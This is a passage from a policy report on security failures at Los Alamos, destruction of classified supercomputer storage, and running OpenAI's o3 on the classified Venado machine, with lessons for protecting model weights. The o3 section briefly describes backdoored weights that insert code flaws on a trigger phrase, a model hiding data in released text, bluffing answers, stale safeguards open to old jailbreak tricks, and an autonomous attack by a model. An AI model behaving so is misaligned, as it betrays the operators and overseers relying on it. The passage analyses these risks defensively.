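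The attack exercises in Order 205.1D come closest to measuring security directly, because they test whether skilled people can get in and whether the defenders notice. The results go to the authorizing official, who can act on them. An AI company could copy this part of the system without the rest. It would need attackers who know how large clusters work, and someone outside the training team with the authority to stop a run if the attackers succeed.

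## Security failures at the laboratories

At the end of 1999 the Department of Energy gave Los Alamos the highest of its three security ratings, as the laboratory's director, John Browne, told the Senate in *Security Issues at Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2000). By the following May, two hard drives containing nuclear weapons information had disappeared from a vault there. Official inquiries have documented four major security failures at Los Alamos between 1993 and 2006. People with legitimate access copied secrets, lost track of them or, in one case, miscounted them, and no outsider broke into the classified network in any of the four.

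A presidential advisory board reviewed about 115 investigations and reports from 1979 to 1999 and found chronic security weaknesses at all the weapons laboratories (Baker and Hamilton, *Science and Security in the Service of the Nation*, 2000).

### Wen Ho Lee's tapes

Wen Ho Lee, a scientist, worked on weapons codes in X Division, the part of Los Alamos that designs nuclear explosives. In 1993 and 1994 he gathered 19 collections of secret and confidential files from the classified computer system, moved them to an unclassified computer and copied 17 of them to nine portable tapes. He made another tape in 1997. The files came to more than 800 megabytes, or over 400,000 pages, according to the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Department of Justice Oversight's *Report on the Government's Handling of the Investigation and Prosecution* (2001). The unclassified computer was accessible from the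 internet, so a hacker could have taken the files without breaking into the classified network.

A monitoring program flagged Lee's transfers in 1993. But it flagged about 180 users in an average week, and the official who saw the warning neither acted on it nor told counterintelligence staff. The department later explained that many scientists were moving data at the time because of a change in the laboratory's computers.

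The FBI had investigated Lee in the early 1980s and began again in 1994, after hearing that he had helped Chinese scientists with computer codes. It could have searched his computer files at any time from 1996 to 1998, and perhaps earlier, according to the Attorney General's Review Team, which the Justice Department set up under the prosecutor Randy Bellows. Poor legal advice and bad communication with the Department of Energy helped to prevent a search. The FBI also wanted Lee to keep his access to secrets so that he would not suspect anything. In August 1997 its director told the Department of Energy to stop taking the investigation into account when deciding on Lee's access, but the department left his access unchanged until December 1998. For most of that time Lee was the main suspect in an espionage case and could freely enter a vault with 50,000 classified documents.

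Lee agreed to a search of his office on March 5, 1999, and investigators then learned of the copying, about six years after it began. The government arrested him that December on 59 counts and held him in solitary confinement. A senior Los Alamos official testified that the files could "change the global strategic balance" in the wrong hands. Nine months after the arrest, prosecutors dropped all but one count, and Lee pleaded guilty to unlawfully retaining national defence information. The judge sentenced him to time served and apologised for his treatment. The tapes were still missing when the Senate subcommittee reported in December 2001, and it is not publicly known whether anyone else read them.

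The two reviews disagree about why the investigation went wrong. The Attorney General's Review Team blamed the FBI but also found that Department of Energy staff had made misleading statements that steered agents towards Lee and his wife. The Senate subcommittee thought the department had taken too much of the blame, because the FBI should have treated the department's inquiry only as a starting point. Both rejected the accusation that investigators picked Lee because of his race, although others in the government had said they did, as Gehrke reported in *Lee Not Targeted Due to Race, According to Attorney General's Review* (2001). For years agents looked for whoever had given China information about the W88 warhead. By September 1999 the government had separated that question from Lee's copying and opened a new investigation into the leak.

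According to Browne, Los Alamos had finished isolating its classified network in about 1994. This did not stop Lee from copying files to a portable tape in 1997. After the case came to light, the laboratory barred computers from handling both classified and unclassified work. Energy Secretary Bill Richardson also accepted a plan to prevent classified data from moving to unclassified systems, according to *Selected Controls over Classified Information at the Los Alamos National Laboratory*, by the department's Inspector General, Friedman.

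### The missing hard drives

The two drives that disappeared in 2000 were each about the size of a deck of cards. They belonged to the Nuclear Emergency Search Team, which needed portable reference data because its members could be called on at short notice to disable a terrorist's nuclear device.

On May 7, 2000, as a wildfire approached the laboratory, two team members went to the vault to move the team's equipment somewhere safer. They apparently found the drives missing, put two backup drives in their place and did not tell senior managers. Browne learned of the loss on June 1. On June 16, investigators found both drives behind a photocopier, outside the vault but inside X Division, in an area that searchers had checked more than once.

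The last formal audit of the drives had been in January, so they could have been missing for as long as five months. The FBI thought they had probably disappeared in March (Route Fifty, *Hard drives probably disappeared in March, FBI says*, 2000). Browne acknowledged that a team member could have taken them home and copied them without anyone knowing. Baker and Hamilton found no proof of what had happened to the drives.

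The vault's rules made the loss hard to trace. Browne testified that 26 people could enter alone and another 57 could enter with one of them as an escort. Nobody had to record who went in, or what they took out, as long as the material stayed within the wider secure area. The government had once required an inventory of every secret document, but this took more staff time as the number of documents grew, and in 1992 the government dropped the requirement for Secret Restricted Data.

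Los Alamos responded by logging entries to vaults, changing every vault's lock combination and shortening the lists of people allowed in. It also began bar-coding high-capacity storage media. Richardson announced that the department would encrypt classified drives, according to Nextgov's *DOE ignored year-old security report* (2000).

Baker and Hamilton added that a collection of secrets can need more protection than any single document in it. They also wanted the department to end its "zero tolerance" policy on security mistakes, because staff who feared punishment would be slower to report a loss.

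### The disks that never existed

In early July 2004 Los Alamos reported two classified computer disks missing. Days later, a laser partly blinded a student who was not wearing eye protection. On July 16 the director, Pete Nanos, suspended all but critical work. GAO's *Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005) reports that managers believed employees had ignored procedures and tried to cover up both incidents.

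Energy Secretary Spencer Abraham then ordered a halt to work with removable classified media across the department, according to AIP's *Abraham and Domenici on Los Alamos Investigation* (2004). NNSA (2004) announced that the resulting inventories had turned up another discrepancy, involving three electronic copies of a document at an office in Albuquerque.

About six months after the alarm, the department concluded that the Los Alamos disks had never existed. The FBI confirmed that staff had recorded bar codes for two disks that nobody had made, according to the Associated Press's *Critical Los Alamos Security Report Released* (2005). The false alarm resulted from a bar-code system that the laboratory had adopted after a real loss.

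NNSA still cut the University of California's fee for running the laboratory by $5.8 million, SpaceWar reported. The penalty was reasonable even though no disks were missing, because records that listed disks nobody had made could also have omitted real ones.

### Classified files in a private home

On October 17, 2006, police in Los Alamos answered a call at the home of a former employee of a laboratory subcontractor. During a drug investigation there, they found a flash drive that appeared to contain images of classified documents, along with several hundred pages, marked classified, that seemed to be from the laboratory. The employee had been scanning such documents for an electronic archive. That project ran from September 2005 to August 2006, so the material had probably been outside the laboratory for at least two months, and possibly more than a year.

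Friedman found that the laboratory had not fully carried out the safeguards planned in 1999. Some classified computers still had ports that could accept portable storage, and the employee had more access than the job required. Friedman considered the employee's violations the apparent root cause, but concluded that weak controls had made them possible. Monitoring by laboratory and federal officials had been inadequate.

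The laboratory secured the open ports, banned portable electronic storage from classified computing areas and temporarily stopped all classified scanning. Guards began making more than 100 random searches a day, according to Fox News (2015). In 2007 the department proposed penalties of $3 million for the University of California, which had run the laboratory until June 2006, and $300,000 for the new contractor. It also ordered the new contractor to make 14 improvements. NNSA confirmed in January 2009 that the contractor had completed them.

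### The remedies and their cost

All these cases involved people who already had some right to be near the secrets. A clearance check can exclude applicants with obvious problems, but it can't show what someone will do years later. The remedies are therefore meant to limit what a trusted person can carry away, or to make sure somebody notices when they take something.

| Remedy | How it works | Main weakness |
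|---|---|---|
| Diskless workstations | Users have a screen and keyboard but no drive, and their files stay on a server in a guarded room | Administrators may still be able to copy files from the server |
| Central media libraries | Specialists store disks and drives, lend them out and count them | A borrower could copy a disk before returning it |
| Port controls | Staff disable or lock the sockets that accept portable storage | A single missed socket can be enough |
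| Logging | Computers and door locks record who copied a file or entered a vault | Somebody has to read the records and act on them |
| Two-person rules | Nobody handles certain material alone | The second person may not pay attention, or may be an accomplice |

Port controls matter even more for model weights. A 2-terabyte model would have filled more than 13,000 of Lee's 150-megabyte tapes, but today it fits on one pocket-sized drive.

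Los Alamos moved towards working without disks by transferring data from removable media to secure networks and destroying the media. It cut the number of these items from more than 80,000 in 2003 to about 35,000, and then to 20,000 during the 2004 halt. It kept those 20,000 in 20 central libraries and inventoried them daily. The number later fell to 4,472, according to GAO's *Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2008), and the laboratory reduced its vaults and similar rooms from 142 to 114.

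With fewer disks and rooms, there is less to guard, but more of the secrets are now on the network, so the controls on what each user can open there matter more. GAO's *Information Security* (2009) found significant problems with how Los Alamos's classified network identified users, limited their access and monitored what they did. The network had about 3,800 users, and the laboratory had spent $433 million on it in eight years.

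A second person also has to be qualified for the job. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Allegation of Unauthorized Derivative Classifier Reviewing Documents* examined an anonymous complaint that a Los Alamos employee was impersonating one of the specialists who review documents before release. The office found no improper release but recommended four changes to keep unauthorised people from reviewing documents.

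The 2004 halt cost far more than any other response with a published cost. Los Alamos estimated the cost at $121 million and NNSA at up to $370 million. The Los Alamos estimate left out some support costs, while NNSA's counted entire units as idle until all their work had resumed, so the true cost was probably in between. The laboratory had not recorded how much time its staff lost.

Most low-risk work, such as administration and unclassified computing, restarted within about a month. Most of the riskiest work, including anything that used classified disks, restarted between October 2004 and February 2005. The delays left scientists on two warhead programmes less time to analyse tests and correct designs. According to GAO, the weapons programmes changed only one major delivery date, and managers said that almost all the laboratory's programmes had caught up by the end of September 2005.

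Baker and Hamilton considered the damage to morale and productivity the most worrying known consequence of the hard drive affair. They heard that some employees could not run programs they needed because the programs took longer than the time between bathroom breaks.

GAO doubted that the improvements at Los Alamos would last. In a second report titled *Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2008), it noted that the actions ordered after the 2006 case were due to end that December, and that the contractor's annual evaluations did too little to reward lasting progress. Later that year, GAO reminded Congress that the laboratory had already failed to sustain its improvements after 2004.

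### The SharePoint attack

In July 2025 attackers got into NNSA's unclassified systems through flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents. Microsoft said three Chinese groups had been exploiting the flaws since as early as July 7 (Salem 2025, *Chinese hackers breach NNSA software, Microsoft says*). The attacks began to affect the Department of Energy on July 18. A spokesman said the damage was minimal and only a small number of systems were involved, Cyber Daily reported.

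*Nuclear Weapons Agency Breached in Microsoft SharePoint Hack* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) quotes a person familiar with the matter as saying that no classified information was known to have been compromised. This is what one would expect if the separation between the networks held.

The attack was not a demanding test of the classified side's isolation, however, because there is no public evidence that the attackers tried to breach it. The reassurances also came within a week, when investigators were unlikely to have finished their work. Full accounts can take much longer. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General reported that, in an earlier case, the department detected an attack in mid-2005 that may have exposed personnel data, but had not told the affected employees by June 2006.

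Attackers could also get in through imported software. In 2020, they reached NNSA through a compromised SolarWinds program. The Department of Energy said the harmful code had stayed on its business networks.

### "Never been breached"

In January 2008, GAO counted 57 incidents at Los Alamos between October 2002 and June 2007 that exposed or may have exposed classified information. Thirty-seven were of the most serious kind. In May 2008, Nextgov reported NNSA's statement that nobody had ever breached its classified networks.

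Both statements can be true if "breached" means that an outsider broke in across the network. No public case from Los Alamos fits that description. Lee's case comes closest, because files left the classified system electronically, but an authorised user moved them. The claim therefore provides some information about outside attacks but almost none about theft by insiders.

The following year, GAO found weak monitoring on the Los Alamos classified network, so even outside attacks could have gone unnoticed. Each division managed the security of its own computers, which produced what GAO called a "patchwork" of practices, according to Route Fifty's *Security lacking for Los Alamos classified network, GAO says* (2009). An intruder using a stolen login might have looked like a legitimate user.

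Insider thefts are harder still to count, because copying a file leaves the original in place. A daily inventory can reveal a missing disk but not an extra copy. *Los Alamos National Lab again under fire for weak computer security* (Nextgov, 2009) reports that GAO was still recommending that Los Alamos inventory all the documents and files on its classified network. Staff may also hide losses they notice. In *Procedures at Los Alamos Questioned* (Los Angeles Times), union officials said that missing drives were not uncommon and that many employees kept quiet for fear of retaliation.

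GAO's total could also be too high, because it includes suspected losses. In one of the 57 incidents, the laboratory could not account for nine disks and similar items that it had probably destroyed before moving the rest to another building.

Investigators learned of Lee's tapes while looking into a different leak, and police found the flash drive during a drug case. These chance discoveries suggest that other thefts went unnoticed. If only one in five deliberate removals becomes known, the two known cases would imply about ten in total. Nobody knows the true fraction, so the public record gives only a minimum.

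## Retiring a machine and destroying its storage

Livermore retired Sierra and its unclassified relatives, Lassen and RZAnsel, at 8 a.m. on September 30, 2025, the same month that El Capitan began regular classified work. Livermore Computing's *Bulletin 590* warned users that Sierra's file system would close on November 3 and that they had to move any data they wanted to keep. During October they could still reach their files through another classified cluster and copy them to other disks or to the long-term archive.

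Livermore had done much the same with Sequoia, which it retired on January 31, 2020. According to Livermore Computing's *Technical Bulletin 533*, its file system was due to close on March 1. Keeping the storage running for another month gives users time to retrieve their files without the expense of running the whole computer. Staff can then take apart the machine, which in Sierra's case had 240 racks on about 7,000 square feet of floor.

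### Why retire a working machine?

Sierra still worked after seven years of weapons simulations and ranked 23rd among the world's fastest computers. SlashGear's *One Of The US' Most Powerful Supercomputers Is No Longer Operating*, which draws on Wired's interview with Livermore's Rob Neely, lists several reasons for shutting it down.

The first is age. Computer parts tend to fail often when they are new, because of manufacturing defects, then run reliably for several years before they begin to wear out. Engineers call this pattern the bathtub curve. Neely said Sierra was approaching the final rise in failures. IBM and NVIDIA no longer made its chips, so replacements would have been hard to find. IBM had also stopped supporting the version of Red Hat Linux that Sierra used.

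Livermore might have worked around some of these problems for a while. Its engineers had tried TOSS on Lassen, and Lassen's parts could have served as spares. But El Capitan was already running in the same building. It scored 19 times as high as Sierra on the standard speed test and could draw a little over three times as much power, so it did nearly six times as much work for each megawatt of capacity. SlashGear considers this the biggest factor.

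The electricity bill alone was probably not enough reason to retire Sierra. At its median draw of 2.9 megawatts, the machine used about 25 gigawatt-hours a year, which would cost $2.5 million at an assumed 10 cents a kilowatt-hour. An old machine also needs administrators, maintenance and security approval, and it takes up space that the next one will need.

The laboratories have retired other machines that were still among the world's fastest. Los Alamos shut down Roadrunner, which had cost $121 million, on March 31, 2013 (Physics Today, *World's first petaflop-capable supercomputer is retired*, 2013). It was five years old and still ranked 22nd in the world, but it used too much energy for the work it did, according to Newser's *Top Supercomputer in 2009 Already Obsolete*. Sequoia ranked 12th when Livermore retired it to free floor space for El Capitan (HPCwire, *Sequoia Decommissioned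 Making Room for El Capitan*, 2020). El Capitan's hardware started to arrive more than two years later.

### The rules for destroying classified storage

The Department of Energy's *Safeguards and Security Program* (2026), an order approved in August 2026, sets less prescriptive requirements than the eight orders it replaced and contains no instructions for destroying a disk. Each laboratory writes its own procedures, which must follow federal regulations, into a security plan that a federal official must approve.

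The Code of Federal Regulations' *Destruction* requires agencies to destroy classified information so completely that nobody can recognise or reconstruct it. NSA publishes lists of shredders, degaussers and similar machines that it has evaluated. Under the Code's *Standards for security equipment*, agencies may use only listed machines for any destruction method that a list covers. If NSA later removes a model from a list, agencies can normally keep using it for up to six years.

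NSA's *Storage Device Sanitization Manual* (2026) gives the most detailed public instructions. It binds only NSA and its contractors, although the equipment lists apply across the government. The manual and the new Department of Energy order appeared after Sierra's shutdown, so Livermore may have followed earlier versions.

| Part | Methods in the 2026 NSA manual |
|---|---|
| Magnetic hard disk | Degauss and then bend the platters; or disintegrate; or burn above 670°C |
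| Heat-assisted hard disk | Burn above 670°C |
| Hybrid drive (magnetic disk plus flash) | Disintegrate or burn whole; or separate the circuit board and treat each part by its own rules |
| Magnetic tape | Degauss; or disintegrate into 2-millimetre particles; or burn above 650°C |
| Flash memory and solid-state drives | Disintegrate in an approved machine; or burn above 500°C |
| Ordinary working memory | Remove all power, including backup batteries, for at least an hour |

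After staff treat a part, they still need a formal decision that the remains are unclassified before the scrap can go to a recycler. The manual also tells staff to process parts in bulk where they can and to mix the debris, which would make it harder to match the fragments of any one drive.

### Why flash needs different treatment

A hard disk stores data in a thin magnetic coating on spinning platters. The drive reads the data from the boundaries between tiny regions magnetised in different directions. A degausser applies a magnetic field strong enough to magnetise all the regions in the same direction, which removes the boundaries and erases the data. This works even if the drive is broken. Staff then bend the platters, so the disk is unusable even if they made a mistake with the degausser.

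A degausser can weaken without any visible sign, which makes mistakes possible. A hard knock or a temperature above 49°C can permanently weaken a degausser that uses permanent magnets. NSA requires a test of the degausser before every session.

Newer heat-assisted disks use a coating that resists magnetic change at room temperature, so the drive briefly heats each tiny spot with a laser as it writes. This resistance lets the disk hold more data, but it also protects the data from a degausser. NSA therefore accepts only burning for these disks, unless its equipment lists add another method.

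Flash memory stores each bit as electric charge trapped inside a layer of insulation, where the charge can stay for years without power. A degausser doesn't erase it because the storage isn't magnetic. Overwriting the drive is unreliable too, because a solid-state drive spreads its writing over spare cells to make them last longer. Old data can remain in cells that the computer can't address.

That leaves physical destruction, and the pieces have to be small. Shredding a hard disk into strips ruins the platters, but a strip of circuit board could carry an undamaged memory chip. NSA's *Policy Manual 9-12* (2014) called for particles about 2 millimetres across. The 2026 edition leaves the size to the equipment lists. Modern flash chips can store 10 gigabits per square millimetre. At that density, a fragment 2 millimetres square would hold 5 gigabytes, about six times as much as Wen Ho Lee copied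 onto all his tapes. Reading the data would be extremely difficult, because cutting the chip severs the wiring to its cells, but Livermore still had Sierra's flash parts ground to powder.

The same fragment matters less for model weights because it would hold only one four-hundredth of a 2-terabyte model. A thief would need hundreds of different readable pieces to assemble the whole model, whereas a short secret, such as a password or the dimensions of a part, could survive on a single piece.

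The hard part is knowing what each component contains. Some solid-state drives look just like hard disks, and any hard disk made for large computer systems since 2012 may have flash memory on its circuit board. If staff mistake a hybrid drive for an ordinary hard disk and only degauss and bend it, the flash memory could survive intact, so they have to check each drive's model number.

### Processors and boards

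NSA's rule for erasing working memory is to leave it without power for an hour. This rule covers most of the memory in a supercomputer, including the fast memory attached to graphics processors. SlashGear reported that Sierra's processors and system boards still went through an industrial shredder.

The likely reason is that a board also carries small chips, such as those holding its firmware, that might retain classified data. To find them, NSA suggests asking the manufacturer for a statement of volatility, which lists the memory in a product. One statement could cover thousands of identical boards and save a great deal of work, but a mistake in it would apply to every board. Shredding the boards removes the need to identify these chips.

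Staff first removed Sierra's lithium-ion batteries by hand, since they can catch fire in a shredder. NSA's own destruction service does not accept batteries of any kind, according to NSA's *Classified Materiel Conversion (CMC)*. The service would also suit a supercomputer badly because it is open mainly to intelligence agencies and some military units, limits many packages to 40 pounds, and expects outside customers to take each hard drive apart and send only the platters and circuit boards.

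### Drives that fail in service

A large machine produces classified scrap throughout its life. Suppose a storage system has 32,000 disks and 1.5% of them fail each year, a fairly typical rate. Staff would have to deal with about 480 failed disks a year, or more than one a day.

Under an ordinary warranty, the vendor sends a new drive and takes back the broken one to repair it or find out what went wrong. But a drive with a burnt-out motor still has its data on the platters, and specialist firms can often recover it. The owner can't wipe the drive with software because it no longer runs. An old Department of Energy notice, *DOE N 205.12*, required staff to sanitize and then destroy any storage that had held classified information and was no longer in use, with no exception for the vendor's property.

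Sandia sought a special warranty for Red Storm's disks as one way around this, but little is public about the terms the laboratories get today. A vendor that never gets its broken parts back loses whatever it could have earned by repairing them, and will probably charge for that. If a batch of drives begins to fail early, the vendor's engineers also can't examine the failed drives from the classified machine, and have to rely on error logs that reviewers have cleared or on failures at other customers.

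Destroying failed disks is mostly a nuisance because disks are cheap. Graphics processors for AI cost tens of thousands of dollars each, so an owner who had to destroy every failed processor board would lose far more. The owner would benefit from settling before purchase which boards can be returned after an hour without power.

### Shredding 32,494 drives

The best published account of destroying storage on this scale comes from Oak Ridge and covers an unclassified system, Alpine. Alpine was the main storage for Summit, Sierra's sister machine, and held 250 petabytes on 32,494 hard drives in 40 cabinets. Oak Ridge kept Summit for a year past its planned retirement at the end of 2023, and had to replace Alpine because its old disks were failing.

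Workers pulled out every drive by hand, about 20 tons of hardware. They put the drives in locked bins and took them to a secure place, where a contractor fed them into a mobile shredder. The shredder could destroy one drive every 10 seconds and up to 3,500 a day, leaving strips a few inches long. Oak Ridge National Laboratory sold the metal for recycling and kept the proceeds.

| | Atlas (2019) | Alpine and other systems (2024) |
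|---|---|---|
| Drives | About 20,000 | About 42,500 |
| Who did the shredding | Oak Ridge staff | Contractor |
| Time | 9 months | Under 2 months |

At full speed, the shredder could have shredded all 42,500 drives in about 12 days, so most of the two months must have been spent removing drives, moving them and waiting. Oak Ridge found the contractor much cheaper than its earlier method, then concluded that owning a shredder would save even more money.

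The same shredder could destroy a classified system's drives, but staff would have to degauss them first. Strips several inches long are too coarse to count as disintegration, but NSA accepts any hard drive shredder for bending the platters of a degaussed disk. At a minute per drive, degaussing all of Alpine's disks would add about 540 hours of work. The shredder's operators would also need clearances or escorts. These costs are manageable compared with the price of a leading machine.

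Oak Ridge shredded Alpine's drives because the data belonged to its users, even though none of it was classified. An AI company would have the same reason to destroy its disks whether or not it trained in isolation, so the additional loss from isolation comes mainly from the processors.

### Reuse and resale

Owners of unclassified government supercomputers have several options before destroying them. Route Fifty described these in 2015 with Jeff Broughton of the National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center, which does open research for the Department of Energy. The centre first tries to trade the machine in, since the vendor can use its parts as spares for other customers. Next it looks for uses in-house. If neither works, the government offers the machine to other federal agencies, then to state and local governments, and finally to the public. The Cheyenne supercomputer in Wyoming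 was offered to the public at auction in 2024 (List, 2024, *Pssst… Wanna Buy An Old Supercomputer?*).

Most old machines go unsold. A buyer who wants a working computer has to pay specialists to dismantle, move and reassemble it, which Broughton said could cost as much as $400,000. The buyer then has to supply power and cooling for a machine that its previous owner found too inefficient to keep.

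Some hardware has gone to researchers. A programme called PRObE, in which Los Alamos was a partner, rebuilt at least three machines of more than 1,000 nodes each for scientists and students. It accepted processors, memory and motherboards but never disks or flash. Each rebuild took two to three months. Just fitting new disks in 4,000 nodes, at five minutes each, would take more than 300 hours. It is unclear whether any of the donated hardware had been used for classified work, or what happened to most of Roadrunner's parts after Los Alamos dismantled it.

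The weapons laboratories therefore lose fairly little when they shred a machine, because they use it until it is nearly worthless to them and its successor can reuse much of the power and cooling equipment.

A company that expects to sell its processors while they are still valuable would lose more. Suppose it spends $1 billion on servers and expects to recover 20% of the price when it replaces them, for a net cost of $800 million. If it has to shred everything, its cost rises 25% to $1 billion, before paying for the destruction. If it had expected to recover only 5%, the increase would be about 5%.

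The same rule affects how a company can pay for the machine. A lender who accepts processors as security for a loan can't seize and sell them if they have to be shredded. An ordinary lease doesn't work either, because the equipment has to be returned at the end. Livermore's lease-to-own agreements avoid that problem because the laboratory ends up owning the machine, but its payments have to cover the whole price.

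A private company could choose a less strict standard, because the classified rules would bind it only if the government classified its models. NSA defines sanitization as preventing recovery by any known technique. NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, written for organisations generally, defines it as making recovery infeasible "for a given level of effort". A company could also encrypt every drive from its first day of use and destroy the keys when it retires the machine, although NSA's manual does not accept this method for classified drives.

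The choice of hardware would matter more than the choice of standard. If the processor boards had no lasting memory that a training job could write to, as in the sections of Red Storm that switched between networks, the company could shred its disks and sell the boards. It would have to specify such boards when it ordered the machine, because checking finished boards chip by chip could cost more than the boards were worth.

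## Commercial AI models on classified machines

In 2025 Los Alamos began running o3, a commercial AI model from OpenAI, on its classified supercomputer Venado. OpenAI had trained the model on other computers before delivering it. OpenAI had to give a copy of the model's weights to people outside the company, and the laboratory had to put an outside product on a network that holds weapon secrets.

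### From open science to o3

Los Alamos National Laboratory, HPE and NVIDIA opened Venado on April 15, 2024, according to the laboratory's *Venado installation opens the door for AI applications at Los Alamos* (2024). The supercomputer has 2,560 Grace Hopper chips, each of which combines an ordinary processor with a graphics processor, and 920 chips with ordinary processors only.

Joshua Keating, a journalist who visited the laboratory in January 2026, put Venado's speed at around 10 exaflops in *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (Vox, April 2026). This must be a low-precision figure, because Venado ranked only 19th in the world by double-precision speed in August 2025.

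OpenAI and the laboratories announced their agreement on January 30, 2025. They had been studying the effects and risks of generative AI in a working laboratory since June 2024, according to Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025). OpenAI and Microsoft were to install o1 or another of OpenAI's "o-series" reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Researchers at all three weapons laboratories would share the model. The agreement didn't specify which one, so OpenAI could deliver o3 when it was ready.

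Accounts differ on when Venado became classified. *Venado's yearlong voyage powers vital AI science* (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025), dated May 15, described the machine as moving to a classified network. Mark Chadwick, who oversees simulation at the lab, said the move had always been planned but happened quickly because AI was advancing so fast. On August 28, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that Venado had moved "earlier this year" and was now running o3. Vox dates the move to August and reports that scientists first used the system for a wide range of research.

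The laboratory's dates are probably more reliable, since it published the first of them three months before August. Both accounts could be partly right if the move began in May and weapons researchers got access in August. The order matters for security because, if o3 ran on the open network first, its weights would have spent up to three months on a less protected machine, though uncleared engineers could have helped fix faults there.

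The move also cut off several open research projects. According to Vox, this was a big reason for buying Mission and Vision.

### Briefcases under guard

Vox reports that OpenAI brought the weights to Los Alamos in May 2025 in locked metal briefcases, with armed security. Vox does not mention encryption. If OpenAI encrypted the drives and sent the key separately, a thief who stole a briefcase could not have used the weights.

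A company can have good reasons to deliver weights by hand even to a site with a one-way link. A file sent through a link like Livermore's first sits on an unclassified server, where an intruder might copy it. The company's own staff can instead carry the weights on drives and watch them until installation. A few drives can also hold far more than Livermore's link can take at once.

Los Alamos banned portable electronic storage from its classified computing areas after the theft discovered in 2006. If Venado was already classified when OpenAI's drives arrived, the laboratory must have made a controlled exception. OpenAI probably could not have taken the drives back once they had been connected to a classified machine.

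### What each side had to trust

Questions to ChatGPT normally travel over the internet to computers that OpenAI or its partners control, but on Venado both the question and the answer stay on the government's network. Vox reports that staff chat with the model from their desktop computers. For classified work, they must use terminals in secured areas, and staff at Livermore and Sandia presumably connect over the encrypted lines between the laboratories.

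OpenAI had to trust the laboratory to keep the model's weights inside. A person can chat with a model without permission to open its weight files, so the main threat is a dishonest administrator or someone who takes over an administrator's account. A review process like Livermore's would stop that person from sending the files out electronically, but the files could fit on a pocket-sized drive, and insiders have carried secrets out of Los Alamos before.

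The model was also less valuable to a thief than OpenAI's unreleased work. OpenAI had released o3 in April 2025, so a thief would have gained unrestricted use of a model that anyone could already pay to use. A company might refuse to send its best unreleased model to the same machine.

OpenAI gave up some control as well. On its own service it can suspend a customer, but it can't remotely switch off a copy on an isolated computer. This could matter in a dispute about permitted uses, such as the one between Anthropic and the Pentagon in early 2026. The laboratory benefits because its supplier can't suddenly withdraw a tool that staff rely on.

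Los Alamos had to trust that nothing harmful came in with the model. The weights are numbers, but some common file formats for weights can also contain program code, which runs when someone opens the file. Staff can insist on a format without code, and they can inspect the separate software that runs the model. But nobody has a reliable way to inspect a large model's weights and rule out hidden behaviour, such as adding a security flaw to computer code whenever a certain phrase appears in the request.

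Like other malicious software on the classified side, such a model could give misleading answers or hide data in text that a user later submits for release.

Ordinary errors are a more likely problem. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, on the online forum LessWrong, drew attention to the Vox article. One reader replied that o3 would bluff about almost anything and hoped that the laboratories used it only for tasks whose results they could verify. Weapons scientists are well placed to check code or a calculation, but would find it harder to check a summary of hundreds of old test reports.

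The danger increases if a model can run commands as well as answer questions. *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (Kelley, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models became available for government work in August 2026, weeks after one of the company's advanced models was involved in an autonomous digital attack. A model that behaved this way on a classified network could not attack computers on the internet, but it would be close to some of the government's most sensitive computers. Vox describes people chatting with o3 on Venado and does not report that o3 can act on other machines.

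The laboratory and OpenAI also needed prompts to stay on the classified system. A question about a weapon can be Restricted Data, and so can the answer. If either reached OpenAI's ordinary staff, the laboratory would have a security breach and the company would have secrets on computers not approved for them. OpenAI therefore can't routinely study conversations from Venado to find faults or improve later models.

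Vox writes that the chatbot now has access to some of the country's most sensitive data on nuclear weapons. A model on a classified network gets such data only if users paste it into their questions or the laboratory connects the model to its files. Los Alamos deliberately keeps some of the most sensitive data on magnetic tapes, off any accessible network.

If the laboratory connects a model to an archive, the model should be able to open only the files that the user is allowed to read. Otherwise, a user could get around the need-to-know rule by asking for a summary. An answer that combines unclassified facts from several files might also be classified.

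### Reviewing uses and updating the model

OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) promised "careful and selective review of use cases" in nuclear security, and advice on AI safety from OpenAI researchers with security clearances. These researchers can discuss a classified project without anyone first removing the secrets. But the word "selective" suggests that they review certain proposals rather than every conversation. OpenAI did not explain whether they can read records of users' questions or veto a use.

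They may have difficult cases to judge. OpenAI described the laboratories' nuclear work as reducing the risk of nuclear war and securing nuclear materials and weapons. Mike Lang, who directs the laboratory's National Security AI Office, suggested to Vox that AI could help develop an explosive that doesn't go off when dropped, and make weapon components cheaper and easier to manufacture. The safer explosive fits OpenAI's description fairly well, but the cheaper components fit only on a generous reading.

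It is unclear how often OpenAI sends updates for the model on Venado, and whether they also arrive in briefcases. Users of a public chatbot get a new version as soon as the company installs it on its servers. On Venado, someone has to bring in and test each new set of weights, along with any changes to the software that runs it. Improvements to the model's safeguards have to arrive the same way, so a trick for getting around them that no longer works on the public version could still work on Venado.

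Microsoft's role is unclear too. OpenAI named Microsoft as a partner in the installation and as its preferred supplier of computing infrastructure, but HPE built Venado and Los Alamos runs it. Microsoft may have supplied some of the software that runs the model, or helped adapt the model to a machine outside Microsoft's cloud.

### Demand and use

Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Vox that demand was overwhelming from the start. "I was surprised how fast people became dependent on it," he said. Los Alamos National Laboratory's 2026 account of the partnership's first year reports that the laboratories increased their use of "super intelligence" models on Venado. Federal agencies now use that term for AI in general, so it does not mean that Venado runs a model more capable than any human.

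These accounts come from people with an interest in the project's success, but Grider's surprise at the demand is believable. Many staff had probably used public chatbots for unclassified work but could not use them for classified questions. A classified tool would clearly be useful to them, even if it were somewhat worse than the public version.

The laboratory's August 2025 announcement says Venado's planned uses include safeguards against biological threats and studies of ageing plutonium. In it, Teresa Robbins, then acting head of NNSA, said the agency was using its computers and AI to analyse diagnostic data, improve the design of experiments and run its facilities better. Los Alamos added that the national laboratories used OpenAI's models for hundreds of applications. That total covers many sites and includes scientific work, so it does not measure classified use.

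Venado also runs ordinary physics simulations. Grider described taking a simulated weapon, giving it a "disease" and blowing it up in 1,000 different ways. A chatbot might help a scientist write the code or interpret the output, but it does not perform the calculation, so heavy use of Venado is not in itself evidence that people are using o3.

### How far the model lags

Los Alamos received o3 about a month after its public release, a short delay for a classified system. But OpenAI released GPT-5 three weeks before the laboratory announced that o3 was running.

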